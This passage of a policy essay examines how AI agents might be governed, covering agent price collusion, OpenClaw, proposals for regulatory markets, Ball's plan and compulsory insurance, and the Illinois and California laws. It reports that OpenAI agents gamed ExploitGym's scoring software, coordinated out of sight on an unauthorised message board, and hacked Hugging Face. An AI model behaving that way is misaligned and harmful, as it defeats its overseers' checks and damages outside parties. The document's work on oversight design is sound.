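Mukherjee and Chang (2025) argue in *Agentic AI* that the risk of unspoken collusion could either fall or rise when both buyers and sellers use agents. Shopping agents that compare forty shops send more customers to the one that cuts its price, which makes high prices harder to maintain. But the other shops' agents can notice the cut and match it within seconds, so the first shop gains little from it.

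Private rule-makers have data that could help them detect price collusion, but little reason to act on it. The operator of an online marketplace sees every seller's prices, so it could run a monitor like the one that curbed collusion in the *Institutional AI* experiment. But marketplaces often charge sellers a percentage of each sale, and card networks' fees also depend partly on the value of payments. Moderately higher prices can therefore increase their income, as long as customers don't buy much less.

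### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 agents attacked the company directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

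The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some of its challenges looked impossible, so many agents tried to trick the software that scored their answers. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the attack grew out of these attempts, and that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring software worked.

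No card network or commerce protocol could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents weren't buying anything and didn't need anyone's permission to take part in a market. Only OpenAI could have stopped them early. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. Hugging Face couldn't inspect that environment. An independent inspector might have noticed the problem in those two months, but only if its job included inspecting agents that OpenAI was still testing.

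OpenAI has plenty of assets and a reputation to protect, so the threat of a lawsuit should influence it more than it would the small provider in the example. That threat did not prevent the attack. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making models do what their developers intend) as of security. Liability gives a company a reason to look for such failures, but the company may still not find them in time.

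### Agents that no network can expel

OpenClaw is open software for running agents on one's own computer. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) puts its monthly users at more than two million. Users can add abilities to their agents from a public registry, and the agents can pay through x402 or other cryptocurrency tools instead of a card network. Nobody runs the whole system, so nobody can expel an agent from it.

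These agents can harm outsiders when they go wrong. Ruan cites an attack that distributed 1,184 malicious add-ons, and a count of more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the public internet in 82 countries. A criminal who takes over an exposed copy could use it to attack people who don't use OpenClaw.

Ruan also checked OpenClaw against a list of 64 functions that a working society of agents should have, and found evidence for at most 19% of them. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs, so the percentage means little to anyone who rejects that theory. A more useful finding is that dozens of independent teams had built tools for agents to communicate and pay, but most had left out the same institutions for settling values and rules. This fits the $50,000 example, since teams earn money from payment tools and seldom from protecting strangers.

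Some companies could still limit the damage. The registry can remove a malicious add-on, a web host can close an account, and the issuer of a stablecoin can often freeze it. But an operator can move to another registry or host, and victims who want to sue may struggle to identify the operator.

### Three proposals

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from government-licensed private firms. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would probably cover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system that rewards companies for joining with protection from some lawsuits. AI companies could also be required to carry liability insurance, as drivers are in most countries. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial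 Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) combines compulsory insurance with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful.

| | Regulatory markets | Ball's plan | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Government sets required outcomes | Private bodies write safety standards; a public commission licenses the bodies | Legislature sets the minimum cover; courts decide who owes what |
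| Who inspects | A private regulator that the company chooses | A private body, once a year | The insurer |
| What passing earns | Legal access to the market | Protection from claims over users' misuse | Cover, more cheaply for safer companies |
| What happens to a lax inspector | Government can restrict, suspend or revoke its licence | The commission can revoke its licence, and every company it certified loses protection | It pays more claims; an insurance regulator can revoke its licence if it can't pay |

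### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark use the example of models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer of an advanced model had to hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would license only companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model would not make it easier for terrorists to produce such weapons. The testing companies could invent their own methods, and developers could choose a company based on cost and efficiency.

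The government would then have to oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. Hadfield and Clark argue that this would also bring inspection the investment and engineers that governments find hard to attract. Elected governments would still decide how much risk to accept, which Hadfield and Clark think engineers in a standards body should not do.

The threat of revoking a licence works only if the government can tell which regulators are lax. That is fairly easy for frequent harms. If customers using agents under one regulator report twice as many wrong purchases as customers under the others, the government will soon notice. Lax oversight of rare harms is much harder to detect. Suppose a lax regulator oversees ten providers like the one in the example, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster. The regulator has about an 82% chance of getting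 through a given year without one, so its record will usually look as good as a careful regulator's. For these risks the government has to judge the quality of the tests, as the expert group would, so it needs its own experts.

Private regulators may also have too few customers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among regulators will be difficult to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. A regulator with three customers would lose a third of its business if it offended one of them.

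### What Ball's plan offers and takes away

Under Ball's plan, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful harm) when a user had misused its model. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Lawmakers could also limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

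Ball would discourage lax inspection by giving developers a reason to avoid lenient bodies. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient one, and B's poorly inspected model then causes a major harm. The commission can revoke that body's licence, and A loses its protection along with B. The threat is weaker if one body has certified most of the industry, because a commission may hesitate to expose every large developer to lawsuits at once. Ball wants several competing bodies, which would reduce this problem.

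Outsiders bear the losses under this plan. If a criminal uses a certified model to empty a stranger's bank account, the stranger can sue the criminal, who has probably vanished, but usually not the developer. Ball compares AI to the telephone, since nobody expects to sue the phone company over a fraudulent call. He also points out that lawyers and other expenses take roughly half the money that tort cases produce, and that juries without special knowledge of AI might otherwise set the first safety standards. These are fair criticisms of lawsuits, but the plan makes strangers better off only if yearly audits prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

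Ball's plan would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face. It keeps a company fully liable for harm from its own use of its models, such as when a model escapes a secure environment and harms other people. So the protection covers misuse by customers, whom a developer can only partly control, but not harm caused by agents in the developer's own laboratory.

### What an insurer would check

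Compulsory insurance would give the provider that had only $2 million a reason to run the safety check. If the law makes it carry $10 million of cover, its insurer can expect to pay out $200,000 a year as long as the provider skips the check. The insurer will charge at least that much, or far less if the provider runs the check, so the provider saves money by spending the $50,000. An insurer also loses its own money if it inspects badly, which gives it a reason to be careful that a private regulator funded by fees doesn't have.

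The minimum cover has to be high enough, though. With cover of only $2 million, the insurer would expect to pay $40,000 a year, so the $50,000 check would again cost more than it saved. No policy is large enough to cover the worst disasters people fear from AI. Weil suggests that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the company had also risked a disaster too large to insure.

Insurance also does nothing about harm that no court would make the company pay for. If agents match one another's prices without communicating, customers who overpay as a result probably have no legal claim, so an insurer has no reason to look for this price matching.

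Insurers may refuse to sell cover if they can't estimate the risk. Ball recalls that by the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law had left vaccine makers, day-care providers and town governments struggling to afford insurance, and some couldn't get it at all. If the law required cover for AI systems and nobody would sell it, the law would in effect ban them. Some people would welcome a ban on the most dangerous systems, but this would be an odd way for a legislature to decide whether to impose one.

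### Inspectors paid by the companies they inspect

The main objection to private regulators is that their customers are the companies they are supposed to control. Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

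Hadfield and Clark think the agencies failed because the law shielded them from liability for their errors and the government did not formally oversee them. Under their own proposal, a regulator that passed bad products would risk its licence, and its competitors would have a reason to report it. But they also describe a failure under government oversight. The US aviation authority relied on Boeing to certify much of its own work, and had too little money to supervise it properly before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. They accept that their model can't work if a government is unwilling to regulate the regulators.

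How governments pay regulators can strengthen or weaken oversight. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game theory study of regulatory markets, warns against paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. AI companies would learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking, and the regulators would then have little reason to develop better tests. The study recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any that miss a danger they should have found.

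The most convincing reply comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes what happened when some factories were instead assigned private auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A similar change is possible for AI, although agreeing on whether a model is safe is harder than repeating a smoke measurement.

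The Hugging Face investigation was a milder case of dependence on the company under inspection. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). SC Magazine UK reports that the groups' study went back to 26 June. The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. They still published the embarrassing finding that hundreds of agents had taken part, but a company that expected worse news could have declined to invite them.

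### What legislatures had done by late 2026

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each must hire an auditor every year, publish the report with sensitive parts removed, and send it to the state.

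The developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version printed before final passage, includes rules meant to limit the resulting pressure on the auditor to be lenient. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must see the full versions of documents that the public sees only in part, and must disclose its conflicts of interest. But the state does not license auditors, so it can't punish a lax one by revoking its licence.

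The audit checks whether the developer has followed the Act, which includes following a safety plan the developer wrote itself. The plan must cover certain subjects, including risks from models used inside the company, but the developer decides what level of danger requires action. A developer could therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a weak plan.

The Act is also about catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These include autonomous cyberattacks on that scale but not price collusion. A $10 million loss like the one in the example counts only if it points to a larger danger. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A stranger whose systems an agent had damaged would not receive that money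 and would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

Other American legislatures had moved towards licensed or state-approved verifiers, which are closer to what Hadfield, Clark and Ball proposed. California's legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026 and sent it to the governor. The bill would have the state designate outside organisations to assess AI systems (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). An earlier version, which stalled in 2025, would have given certified companies some protection from liability (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). Fathom, the group behind the bill, lists Ball as a fellow.

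Virginia ordered a study of such verifiers in April (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. In Congress, supporters of independent verification introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In October a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, the opposite of Ball's bargain, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

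The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. The risk is greatest where a certificate takes away a victim's right to sue. Illinois avoided this by not offering developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for an audit, but an audit that developers can pass without effort may still change little.
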